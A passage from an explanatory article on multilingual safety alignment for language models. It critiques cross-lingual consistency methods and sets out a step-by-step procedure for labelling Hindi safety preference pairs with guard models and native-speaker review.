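| Self-distillation | Translations of the prompts | The English prompt and the model's reasoning about it |
| Consistency loss | Translations of the prompts | Labelled pairs, and a shared internal representation of each prompt |

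In *LaCoMSA*, Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen criticise earlier methods for relying on translation systems or English-biased signals, but their own method rewards an answer in a lower-resource language for having an internal representation similar to that of its English counterpart.

Such methods can bring other languages up to the model's English standard, but they can't correct that standard. The consistency loss is the most exposed to bad labels, since a wrong label in the English pairs would affect all ten languages. It also works against differences that should exist between languages. If a question about buying khat has the same representation in English and Amharic, the model has less chance to learn that the purchase may be a crime for one asker and an ordinary errand for the other. Someone also still has to judge the trained model's answers in Swahili or Kurdish, so labelling errors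 can distort the test even when they don't affect the training.

### A procedure for adding one language

The steps below combine evidence from the studies cited here, none of which tests the steps as a whole. They are for a team that wants to add Hindi preference pairs to an existing dataset.

1. **Build a small test set.** Collect 200 prompts that Hindi speakers wrote themselves, some of them in Latin letters, with one safe and one unsafe answer to each. Have two native speakers label all 400 answers and a third settle disagreements. At one minute per answer and 18 dollars an hour, the two main annotators cost about 240 dollars. With 200 unsafe answers, the team can measure a miss rate of 20% to within about six percentage points.
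2. **Compare labellers on it.** Run several guards and at least one general model, with the policy in English, on the original answers and on English translations. Record the miss rate, the false-positive rate and the share of prompts on which each labeller separates the two answers correctly. Choose two labellers that seldom miss the same unsafe answers.
3. **Set the thresholds.** Choose them on half of the prompts and check them on the other half. If no threshold gives acceptable error rates, skip to step 6.
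4. **Label and pair.** For a harmful prompt, accept only a refusal as the chosen answer, and only if both labellers call it safe. Require both to flag the rejected answer if there are enough candidates.
5. **Read the results.** Have a native speaker read 300 finished pairs in Hindi, not in translation. If none has an unsafe chosen answer, the true rate is probably below 1%. Also read 100 answers that both labellers passed and 100 that the pipeline discarded, to find shared misses and lost refusals.
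6. **Fall back on English if necessary.** If the labels are too poor, use self-distillation or the consistency loss with translated prompts, provided that the model is already safe in English and writes coherent Hindi. Spend the annotators' time on local harms, which English data won't cover.
7. **Test with people.** Have native speakers judge a sample of the trained model's answers to both harmful and harmless prompts that played no part in the earlier steps. If a guard scores the rest, use one that didn't label the training pairs.
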